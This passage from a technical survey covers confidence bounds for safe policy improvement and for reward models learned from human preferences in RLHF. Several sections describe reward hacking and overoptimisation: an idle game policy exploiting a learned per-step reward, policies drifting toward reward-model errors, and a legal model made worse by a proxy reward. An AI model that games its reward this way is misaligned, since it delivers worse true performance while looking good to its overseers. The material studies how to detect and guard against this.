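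where $s$ is the standard deviation of the capped values. The largest possible value now appears only in the last term, which shrinks roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and this value is the cap rather than the largest weight. A low cap throws away real returns, and a high cap inflates the last term. The algorithm chooses $u$ on one twentieth of the test runs and computes the bound on the rest, because choosing the cap that makes the bound look best on the same runs would be another form of multiple comparisons.

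This bound requires independent runs and nonnegative values. The other two bounds in the 2015 paper assume more and usually need fewer runs. Student's $t$ treats the average $\bar X$ as normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its standard error (about 1.65 for large samples at $\delta = 0.05$). The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded values, with replacement, and sets the bound from the spread of their averages, correcting for bias and skew. It assumes that the recorded values represent the distribution they came from well. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses either bound "semi-safe" because its error rate can exceed $\delta$.

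To compare the three, they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, chosen because its long upper tail resembles that of reweighted returns. They computed a 95% lower bound from each sample and counted how often it exceeded 100 over 100,000 trials. A valid bound exceeds the true mean at most 5% of the time.

| Bound | What it assumes about the values | How often it exceeded the true mean |
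|---|---|---|
| Capped inequality | None is negative | Never |
| Student's $t$ | Their average is normally distributed | Less than 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
| Bootstrap | The sample resembles the distribution | About 5% at all sample sizes |

With 1,000,000 trials and samples as small as 5, Thomas found that the bootstrap's error rate was above 5%, though close to it over most of the range of sample sizes. The capped inequality's 95% bound was never wrong, but such a bound is lower than it needs to be, so some candidates that are real improvements fail the test.

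This distribution is mild compared with what long runs produce. Its standard deviation is 0.7 times its mean, whereas in the 90% and 99% example the weights have a standard deviation 74 times their mean. Its rare values are also large, which is the harmless case, because most samples miss them and the lower bound comes out too low. Rare small values are dangerous because missing them can push the bound above the true mean. Suppose a policy earns a return of 1 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest, and we test it on 100 of its own runs. In 37% of such tests every return is 1, so the sample has no spread and Student's $t$ gives a lower bound of exactly 1, above the true mean of 0.99. The bootstrap gives the same bound, because it can only resample identical values. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.88 from the same sample. The bootstrap is therefore a poor choice if the main worry is a rare disaster,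 although Thomas and colleagues point out that medical researchers routinely rely on it.

### Results on three tasks

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure with $\delta = 0.05$ on a grid world, Mountain Car and an advertising problem. The grid world is a 4-by-4 board on which every step subtracts 1 point, and the initial policy is handwritten and decent. Thomas reports in the dissertation that with 50 runs, only one version changed the policy. That version used the bootstrap, and it used cross-validation on the training set to decide how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. With 700 runs, every version found an improvement.

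On Mountain Car, the capped inequality needed the most data and the bootstrap the least. With cross-validation, the capped inequality could find an improvement with 400 runs instead of 900. With 5,000 runs, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

In the advertising problem, the policy chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a website, and the data came from a Fortune 20 company. Clicks are so rare that most runs contain none. In Thomas's version, the initial policy gets a click 0.432% of the time. He tested a policy known to be better using 100,000 recorded runs, 90% from the initial policy and 10% from a policy that picked advertisements at random. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, high enough to justify the switch. Two million simulated runs of the new policy gave a click rate of 0.496%. When the procedure also had to find the new policy, the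 bootstrap versions improved on the initial policy with as few as 1,000 runs.

In experiments that repeated the procedure as new runs came in, Thomas and colleagues counted how often the test passed a policy below the required level. This never happened in the grid world or in the advertising problem, which had only 10 trials, and on Mountain Car the rate was under 0.6%. Even a test that wrongly passes 5% of bad policies would be expected to produce such low rates, because a sensible search mostly proposes good ones. The 5% limit can be trusted for the capped inequality because it is proved. The other two bounds have no such proof, and the gamma experiment, where every error counted, tests them harder than these tasks do.

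Runs in the grid world and the advertising problem last at most 10 steps. Thomas says many problems are still too hard for the method, particularly those with long runs or with a candidate very different from the baseline.

### Changing the policy only where data are dense

Another approach restricts the candidate policy instead of testing it at the end. Laroche and colleagues call theirs safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), where "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline, not resampling. The algorithm counts how often the data contain each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. For example, suppose the baseline picks three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the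 third appears too rarely in the data. The new policy keeps 0.2 for the third and gives 0.8 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's performance is below the baseline's by no more than

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{predicted gain},$$

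where $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The predicted gain is how much better the new policy does in a model of the environment fitted to the data. The permitted loss grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which roughly measures how many steps matter, so long runs hurt this method far less than they hurt importance sampling.

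The constants are large, though. The grid world in their experiments has 25 situations, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With $N = 20$, a setting they used, and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is about 128, so the theorem allows a loss more than 100 times the largest possible return. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes how to fix the tolerated loss and solve for the threshold instead. Under the formula above, ignoring the predicted gain, a tolerated loss of 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million observations.

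The experiments are therefore better evidence for SPIBB than the theorem is. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets and measured average performance in the worst 1%, with a baseline that scores 0.4 where the best policy scores 0.6. An ordinary algorithm, which relies on its fitted model everywhere, fairly often learned disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that one or two lucky outcomes made them look good. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline except with a low threshold and only 10 runs of data. The 2015 procedure was also nearly safe, but it stayed further from the best policy and did best with $\delta$ set to 0.9, which guarantees almost nothing. On a simulated helicopter, with a neural network and approximate counts, SPIBB improved on the baseline, while the same network without SPIBB did worse than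 the baseline.

SPIBB needs the probability that the baseline assigns to each action, and nobody can specify these probabilities when the baseline is a doctor. Decision Points RL, the algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, does not need them. A decision point is a situation in which some action occurs at least $N$ times in the data and has an estimated value no lower than that of the baseline's usual behaviour there. The algorithm recommends an action at these points and leaves all other decisions to the current decision-maker. It estimates values from the returns of whole runs, so it can identify a good action that leads to many different rare situations. Methods that penalise every rare situation tend to avoid such an action.

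Its bound limits the loss to

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{C}{\delta}},$$

where $C$ counts only the pairs of situation and action that occur at least $N$ times. In the 25-situation grid world $C$ can't exceed 100, so with $N = 20$ the permitted loss is at most about 12. That is a tenth of SPIBB's figure but still more than any policy could lose.

The two lines of work differ on how much SPIBB's performance drops when it has to estimate the baseline from data. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, proved that a guarantee still holds and found little loss of performance. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* reports clearly worse results in the worst cases, on a grid world where the baseline is optimal except in a few squares, where it picks the worst move 90% of the time. These findings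 can both be right, because a guarantee this loose can hold even when performance drops a lot.

On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, Decision Points RL was the only one of four methods with estimated performance above the doctors'. It left more than 95% of decisions to them, so they would have few recommendations to review. These figures are off-policy estimates from old records, and nobody has treated patients with the resulting policy. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) also block actions that the data can't show to be safe, given a list of unsafe situations. They report better average and worst-case performance than without the block, especially when data are scarce.

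Counting works only if situations recur, but two users seldom type the same prompt, and a language model seldom gives the same long response twice. Almost every count would be 0 or 1, so a policy that strictly followed SPIBB's rule would copy its predecessor nearly everywhere.

### What is missing when the data are preferences

All these methods need recorded rewards, which preference labels don't contain. The 2015 test averages reweighted returns, while SPIBB and Decision Points RL estimate the value of each action from the rewards that followed it.

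With language models, a team can avoid importance sampling because it can generate responses from the candidate without showing them to users. It still has to score those responses, and the obvious substitute for the missing reward is a reward model fitted to the training labels. The proof still holds with learned reward in place of ground-truth reward, but it then guarantees only that the procedure will rarely return a policy whose average *learned* reward is below the baseline's.

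A candidate worse than the baseline can pass the test if the reward model wrongly scores it higher, and a larger test set only makes it more likely to pass. Holding out data protects against chance errors in the test runs, which average out, but not against the reward model's error, which remains because the same model scores every response. A guarantee about ground-truth reward therefore also needs a bound on that error.

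## Putting confidence bounds on a reward learned from preferences

A reward model's error depends on which policies it is used to compare. Preference labels determine some differences in reward precisely but leave others uncertain, so a bound on a candidate policy's improvement has to account for how the candidate differs from the baseline.

### What comparisons identify

Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, their labels don't determine the overall level of the reward for any prompt. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone, the reward $r(x,y)+c(x)$ predicts exactly the same labels as $r(x,y)$. A reward model might score every answer to a maths question 5 points higher than every poem, and no number of these labels would show whether that gap was correct.

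This doesn't affect the difference between two policies that answer the same prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big]\Big]=V(\pi)-V(\pi_b).$$

The unknown $c(x)$ cancels because it enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on labels without fitting a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, write the reward as a multiple of the log-ratio between an optimal policy and a reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term involves a sum over all possible responses, but the method never has to compute it because it drops out of every comparison.

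The cancellation fails if the two policies face different prompts, as when a team scores the baseline on last year's questions and the candidate on this year's. It can also fail when runs differ in length. Suppose raters compare video clips of 25 steps each. A bonus of 0.01 per step would add 0.25 to both clips, so the labels can't be used to tell whether the true reward includes it. But a policy that keeps a game going for 100,000 steps would collect 1,000 from this bonus, while one that finishes in 1,000 steps would collect 10.

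### A lower bound on the improvement

The calculation is simplest when the reward is linear. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that

$$r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\varphi(x,y),$$

where $\varphi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the response, called features, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, the features can be the outputs of a pre-trained network with its last layer removed. Fitting the reward model then means fitting a new last layer.

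Let $v$ be the difference in average features between the candidate and the baseline,

$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(x,y_b)\big],$$

so that the candidate's improvement is $\theta\cdot v$. For the $i$-th labelled pair, let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of its two responses. The reward gap in that pair is $\theta\cdot z_i$. The matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top}$$

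records how much the labelled pairs vary in each feature, and in which combinations.

For any weights $\theta$, the quantity $\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta)}$ is the root-mean-square difference between the reward gaps that $\theta$ and the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ predict on the labelled pairs. The confidence set contains every $\theta$ for which this quantity is at most a radius $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty weight in RLHF.) The radius has to be large enough for the set to contain the ground-truth weights $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

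The lower bound is the smallest improvement that any $\theta$ in the set allows. Splitting the improvement into $\hat\theta\cdot v+(\theta-\hat\theta)\cdot v$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the second part gives

$$\big|(\theta-\hat\theta)\cdot v\big|=\big|\Sigma^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\cdot\Sigma^{-1/2}v\big|\le\beta\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

Some $\theta$ on the edge of the set reaches this limit, so the lower bound is exactly

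$$\hat\theta\cdot v-\beta\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

If the set contains $\theta^*$, this bound is correct for every $v$, and so for every candidate. A team can compute it for a thousand policies and choose among them without dividing $\delta$, whereas a test like the one in the 2015 procedure is valid for only one candidate. Covering every $v$ requires a larger $\beta$. The team also has to estimate $v$ by sampling responses from both policies. Bounding the sampling error takes its own share of $\delta$ and fresh prompts for the final candidate, but no further labels.

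Here is an example with two features. Let the first measure how directly a response answers the question, and the second how heavily it cites sources. Suppose that

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \beta=0.1,\qquad \hat\theta=(1,\;0.8).$$

The labelled pairs typically differ by $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$ in directness but only by $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ in citations. Candidate A is more direct than the baseline, and candidate B cites more.

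| Candidate | $v$ | Estimated improvement | $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.40 | 5 | −0.10 |

B has the better estimate, but only A has a positive lower bound. The multiplier in the fourth column is the candidate's change divided by the typical difference in the labelled pairs. A changes directness by 0.3, less than the typical 0.5. B changes citations by 0.5, five times the typical 0.1, so an error too small to notice on the labelled pairs becomes five times as large for B. The least favourable weights for B are $(1,-0.2)$, which would mean that raters slightly dislike citations. These weights predict nearly the same reward gaps on the labelled pairs as the fitted weights do.

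Labeling more pairs of the same kind would leave $\Sigma$ unchanged and shrink $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. B's bound would reach zero with 56% more labels, but overtaking A's would take about 19 times the current number. The team could instead label pairs that differ more in citations. At the same $\beta$, a typical difference of 0.125 instead of 0.1 would bring B's bound to zero.

### Coverage

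Coverage is how well the labelled pairs represent the changes that a candidate makes. In the linear case, $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ measures coverage, with small values meaning good coverage. The same data set can cover one candidate well and another badly. If the labelled pairs never differ in some feature that the candidate changes, the labels give no finite lower bound.

Zhu and colleagues use a small example to show why it matters to subtract the baseline first. Take one prompt and two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The features differ by $(0,1)$, so preference labels carry no information about the first weight, and the uncertainty about the first response's own reward is unlimited. The uncertainty about its advantage over the second response is finite, because the first feature cancels. The first feature's contribution to the reward, which is the same for both responses, is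 the linear version of the constant $c(x)$.

When some directions have no coverage, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to $\Sigma$ to make it invertible. They also assume a limit $B$ on the length of the weight vector and enlarge the radius to account for it. The bound is then finite in every direction, but in a direction with no coverage it depends entirely on the assumed $B$.

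They also prove that ignoring coverage can lead to a worse policy. In a task with four actions and a certain way of sampling comparisons, the policy that simply follows the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n > 1$. The shortfall of a policy chosen by pessimism shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

### How large the radius has to be

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with $\lambda=0$ and full coverage, a radius of

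$$\beta=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{2+e^{-m}+e^{m}},$$

is large enough, where $m$ limits the size of the reward gaps. (In this lemma they set $m$ to their limit on a single reward. In a later theorem they use twice that, which is safer because two rewards of opposite sign can differ by twice the limit.) The constant $C$ is unspecified, which makes the formula useful for seeing how the radius scales but not for computing a bound.

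The quantity $\kappa$ is the variance of a label when the gap is at its largest. If raters prefer one response 98% of the time, a few hundred labels give only a rough estimate of the gap, and at 99.97% nearly all the labels are identical. Raising the permitted gap from 4 to 8 makes the radius 53 times as large, and offsetting that increase takes about 2,800 times as many labels.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, supply the missing constant. For linear rewards with full coverage and $\lambda=0$, their radius is

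$$\beta=\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They describe the advance as removing a term, $\lambda B^2$, that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. But Zhu and colleagues' bound also lacks this term when $\lambda=0$, which Zhu and colleagues allow whenever $\Sigma$ is invertible. For linear rewards, the main gain is that a team can now compute a numerical bound.

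In the two-feature example, with $\delta=0.05$ and no reward gap above 1, a radius of 0.1 takes about 38,000 labels. With that many labels, the usual standard error for B's improvement would be about 0.05. This would give an approximate 95% lower bound of 0.31 instead of −0.10, and B would pass. That calculation assumes that B was chosen before seeing these labels and that the estimate is normally distributed, which Zhu and colleagues show is correct in the limit of many labels. The proven bound's margin is nearly six times as wide because it covers every candidate at once and assumes that every label is only as informative as the least informative one.

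In a large model, the number of features affects the radius far more than $\delta$ does. With 4,096 features, cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the radius by only 1.3%, but reaching a radius of 0.1 with reward gaps of up to 4 would take about 1.4 billion labels. A team with a reward model that large would have to use fewer features or accept an approximate bound.

The change is larger for rewards that aren't linear in their parameters, as in a neural network. Zhu and colleagues' bound for this case contains a term that depends on the reward function's curvature and doesn't shrink as labels are added. Chen and colleagues prove that the error can shrink to zero. Their $\Sigma$ replaces the feature difference with the gradient of each reward gap with respect to the parameters. One version of their theorem evaluates these gradients at the fitted parameters, so the team doesn't need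 to know the true parameters.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet for large networks. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ must be positive, so the labelled pairs must carry some information about every combination of parameters. Since $\Sigma$ is an average of $n$ rank-one matrices, this is impossible with fewer labels than parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters would need at least 7 billion labels for the theorem to apply. The theorem also requires the number of labels to exceed a certain threshold and the parameters to be limited to a small enough region.

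With small networks, the smallest eigenvalue is a useful guide to which pairs to label. Chen and colleagues fitted an 84-parameter reward model for a simulated running robot, using 100 comparisons labelled by the environment's own reward function. It predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 trajectories picked at random raised this to 77%, while 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. The network's output layer had no constant term. Such a term would have added the same amount to both sides of every comparison, making the smallest eigenvalue zero.

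All of these results assume that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward. Nika and colleagues find that if the true reward is not linear in the features, the bound on how far the trained policy falls short includes a constant term that more labels cannot reduce.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian method starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the labels to get a posterior, which assigns a probability to each reward function given the data. To bound a policy's performance, the method draws many reward functions from the posterior, computes the policy's value under each, and takes a low quantile of those values, such as the 5th percentile.

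Earlier Bayesian methods that learned from demonstrations required too much computation, because testing each proposed reward function meant finding the best policy for it, which took more than 10 hours of training for an Atari video game. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) avoided this by using rankings of recorded games. With the Bradley–Terry formula, checking a reward function against a ranking only requires adding up its rewards over each recording. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further under the name Bayesian REX.

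Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to summarise each screen of the game in 64 numbers, called features. The training tasks include predicting the next screen, working out which action the player took between two screens, and predicting the rankings. The method then freezes the network and defines the reward as a weighted sum of the features, so only the weights remain uncertain. A policy's value is the same weighted sum of its average feature totals per game, so a team can play the games once and reuse the totals for every sampled reward function. With 66 preference labels, drawing 100,000 reward functions took about five minutes on a laptop.

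Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on four policies from different stages of training on the true game score, and on a policy that never acts. The Breakout test also included a policy trained on the most probable learned reward. The preference labels came from true scores, not from people.

| Game and policy | Average predicted value | 5% quantile | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest of the four | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
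| Beam Rider, strongest of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest of the four | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, strongest of the four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

Beam Rider is the report's clearest case of an uncertainty estimate detecting reward hacking. The average prediction was badly wrong about the idle policy. Better players survive longer, so most of the plausible reward functions gave a small positive reward for every step. The idle policy lasted 99,994 steps before the emulator timed out, so a reward of about 0.001 per step was enough to give it the highest average. Other plausible reward functions gave each step a slightly negative reward, and over so many steps these pushed the quantile far below zero.

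The Breakout results are less encouraging. The idle policy, which never releases the ball, had a higher quantile than the weakest policy that plays. The policy with by far the best score had the worst quantile because it hit layers of bricks that were never reached in the ranked games, the best of which scored only 32. Brown and colleagues corrected both mistakes by adding two games to the ranking, one by the high-scoring policy at the top and one by the idle policy at the bottom. The high-scoring policy's quantile changed to 289.1 and the idle policy's to −13.5.

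The method also correctly ranked games played by people. In Beam Rider, a good player had a quantile of 5.8 and a true score of 1,092, while a bad player had a quantile of 4.5 and a true score of 396. A player who moved and fired but tried not to hit anything had a quantile of 2.4 and a true score of 176, and one who sought out enemy bullets had a quantile of 0.8 and a true score of 0.

### What a posterior quantile guarantees

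Brown and colleagues aim for a lower bound that is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the demonstrator's true reward function, and they use the posterior quantile as that bound. A posterior quantile is not guaranteed to meet this goal. For $\delta = 0.05$, a frequentist lower bound must exceed the true value in at most 5% of data sets, whatever the true reward function is. A 5% posterior quantile exceeds the true value 5% of the time on average over reward functions drawn from the prior, but it may do so much more often for a particular reward function.

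Suppose the estimate of a candidate's improvement is normally distributed with a standard error of 1, and the prior for that improvement is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the team expects training to help, it might centre the prior on 2. The posterior quantile is then positive whenever the estimate exceeds 0.33, so a candidate that is very slightly worse than the baseline passes 37% of the time. If the team centres the prior on 0, the estimate has to exceed 2.33, and the same candidate passes 1% of the time. A frequentist test uses no prior, requires an estimate above 1.64, and passes the candidate 5% of the time.

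The optimistic prior may be reasonable. If most of the team's candidates really are improvements of about that size, the team will test few slightly worse ones. The posterior also gives the probability that this particular policy is good enough, which is what the executive in Thomas's example wanted to know. But that probability is only as reliable as the prior, and it doesn't establish the guarantee required for high-confidence policy improvement.

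With enough data in every direction, the prior matters less and the two kinds of bound nearly agree. Bayesian REX had far less data than that. Its 66 labels covered every pair among 12 recorded games, whose feature differences can span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions. In the other 53 or more, the labels carried no information, so the plausible rewards depended on the prior. A team relying on such a quantile should at least recompute it under several priors.

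### Ensembles and dropout

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence set may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. Engineers usually use an ensemble or dropout instead. An ensemble is a group of reward models with the same design, each trained from different random starting parameters. Engineers treat a response's score as reliable if the models roughly agree on it and lower the score if they disagree. Dropout produces a similar spread of scores from a single network by switching off randomly chosen units each time the network scores the response.

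These methods take less compute than a full posterior over a large network, and they have had practical successes. But Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* that it remains "largely unexplained" why an ensemble's spread should track uncertainty about human preferences.

Suppose, in the linear case, that the two responses in each labelled pair always cite sources equally heavily. Ordinary gradient training changes weights only in directions in which the paired responses differ, so it never changes the weight on citations. If every model in the ensemble starts with that weight at zero, they all end with it at zero, with no spread between them. If the starting weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the models' estimates of candidate B's improvement vary with a standard deviation of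 about 0.05, because B changes citations by 0.5. Either way, the spread reflects how the engineer initialised the models, even though the labels are compatible with any weight on citations.

Disagreement within an ensemble of neural reward models often grows away from the training data, but models with the same design and the same labels can share a mistake. If raters reward confident wrong answers, every member of the ensemble will learn to score such answers highly. To use the spread of the ensemble's scores as a confidence bound, a team would need evidence that the true reward lies within it as often as claimed, including on the candidate policy's responses. Held-out labels on the baseline's responses would test this only for the baseline.

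Xu and colleagues propose a different method, based on how often raters have compared each behaviour. If a behaviour wins every comparison, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is infinite, even if it was compared only three times. Xu and colleagues instead treat comparisons as votes on the probability that a behaviour beats an average one. Starting from a flat prior, three wins out of three give this probability a mean of 0.80 and a 5% quantile of 0.47. With 75 wins out of 100, the mean is lower, at about 0.75, but the 5% quantile is higher, at 0.67, so a cautious policy would choose the second behaviour.

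Neural networks extend this idea to behaviours that nobody has compared. In mazes and simulated robot control, Xu and colleagues report better results than the other methods they tested, particularly in the worst cases, and they also apply their method to language models. The method still does not provide a proven bound. It uses the same labels to fit the prior and then to update it, so each label counts twice, which would tend to make the model too certain.

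### Why a low average error is not enough

Teams often judge a reward model by its error on held-out comparisons. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) summarises a mathematical study of whether a small error guarantees that a policy trained on the reward model will be good. The study defines a data distribution as safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on it leads to a policy with regret below $L$. The average error is a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best possible performance, scaled so that the worst possible policy has regret 1.

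If the data give every action in every situation some probability, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the distribution safe. The trouble is how small. Even in the most favourable case, their sufficient condition is

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,D_{\min},$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. If that probability is one in a million and the team will tolerate a regret of 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000007. The study shows that this condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$ in general.

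A reward model can be very wrong about something rare and still have a very low average error. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary prose, all with low rewards, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose such emoji answers make up one in 10,000 of the training responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives them the highest score of all. If it is right about everything else, its average error is about 0.0001 of the reward range, but a policy that maximises the learned reward will still give the harmful emoji answer every time.

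More varied data don't always solve this. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that have no behaviour in common, no data distribution is safe. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% or less of the data.

The penalty for leaving the starting policy doesn't rule out the problem either. The study proves a similar result for RLHF with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, provided that for every prompt there is some bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. For example, if a bad response has a starting probability of one in a million and the penalty weight is 0.1, moving all the probability to that response incurs a penalty of $0.1\times\log(1{,}000{,}000)\approx1.4$. If the reward model scores it 1.4 above every other response, and scores the others equally, the policy that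 maximises the penalised objective gives the bad response more than half the time.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with a low average error can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas expects neural networks to do better than the worst case in many settings. There is still some reason to worry in practice, because Zhu and colleagues cite an experimental finding by Gao and colleagues that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a learned reward. An optimiser finds some errors that a random sample of responses would almost never contain.

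The linear bound deals with this problem by allowing more error for candidates that go further beyond the labelled pairs. In the citations example, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on those pairs can mean an error of 0.5 in candidate B's improvement, so the bound multiplies the error by 5. Held-out accuracy has no such multiplier, so a neural reward model could pass a test on 100,000 comparisons of the baseline's responses and still be wrong about the one habit that the candidate has learned.

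An accurate reward model doesn't ensure that training makes progress, either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if the rewards of a policy's responses vary too little, the training objective becomes nearly flat, and optimisation can be extremely slow even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. Training would then probably produce a candidate so close to the baseline that its improvement is too small to pass a safety test.

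## Searching for a candidate that is likely to pass

A search that only maximises the learned reward tends to find policies whose learned reward exceeds their true reward. A more cautious search gives up some estimated improvement to avoid changes that the labels barely cover. If its measure of uncertainty is valid, the search itself provides the guarantee. Otherwise, the team still has to test the candidate separately, but it is more likely to pass.

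### Why maximising the estimate finds its errors

Suppose each response's learned reward is its true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses whose learned reward is 4 above the mean then have true rewards that average only 2 above it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this calculation to show that, with errors of this kind, optimisation keeps raising the true reward, but more slowly than the learned reward. For the true reward to fall, the errors usually have to get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

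Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect, which they call overoptimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used them to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against each one, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

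$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and the starting policy scores 0. The team chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

If the formulas hold at large enough divergences, they also give the point at which the new policy becomes worse than its predecessor. Under best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

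More labels helped once there were more than about 2,000, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the effect of the number of labels. Their setup also leaves out human labeling mistakes, because the gold model always preferred the response it scored higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits win rates judged by GPT-4 for policies trained directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model.

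The problem persists in current training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical task in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training climbed to 72%. On a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The training scores came from rubrics instead of a model fitted to preference labels, and a fall from a peak doesn't show that the policy ended up worse than its predecessor. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal model that did end up worse. After training against a proxy reward, its accuracy on 320 held-out examples was 43 percentage points lower than before. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

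An imperfect reward isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error does no harm if it is the same for every response, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that even some errors that change the ranking of policies are harmless or helpful during training. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviours that optimisation moves towards. A team seldom knows this in advance, so it makes sense to plan for the worst case.

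### Maximising the worst-case improvement

Let $\mathcal R$ be a confidence set of reward functions, such as the set of weights around the fitted ones in the linear case. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the performance of $\pi$ if $r$ were the true reward. The search picks

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_b)\big].$$

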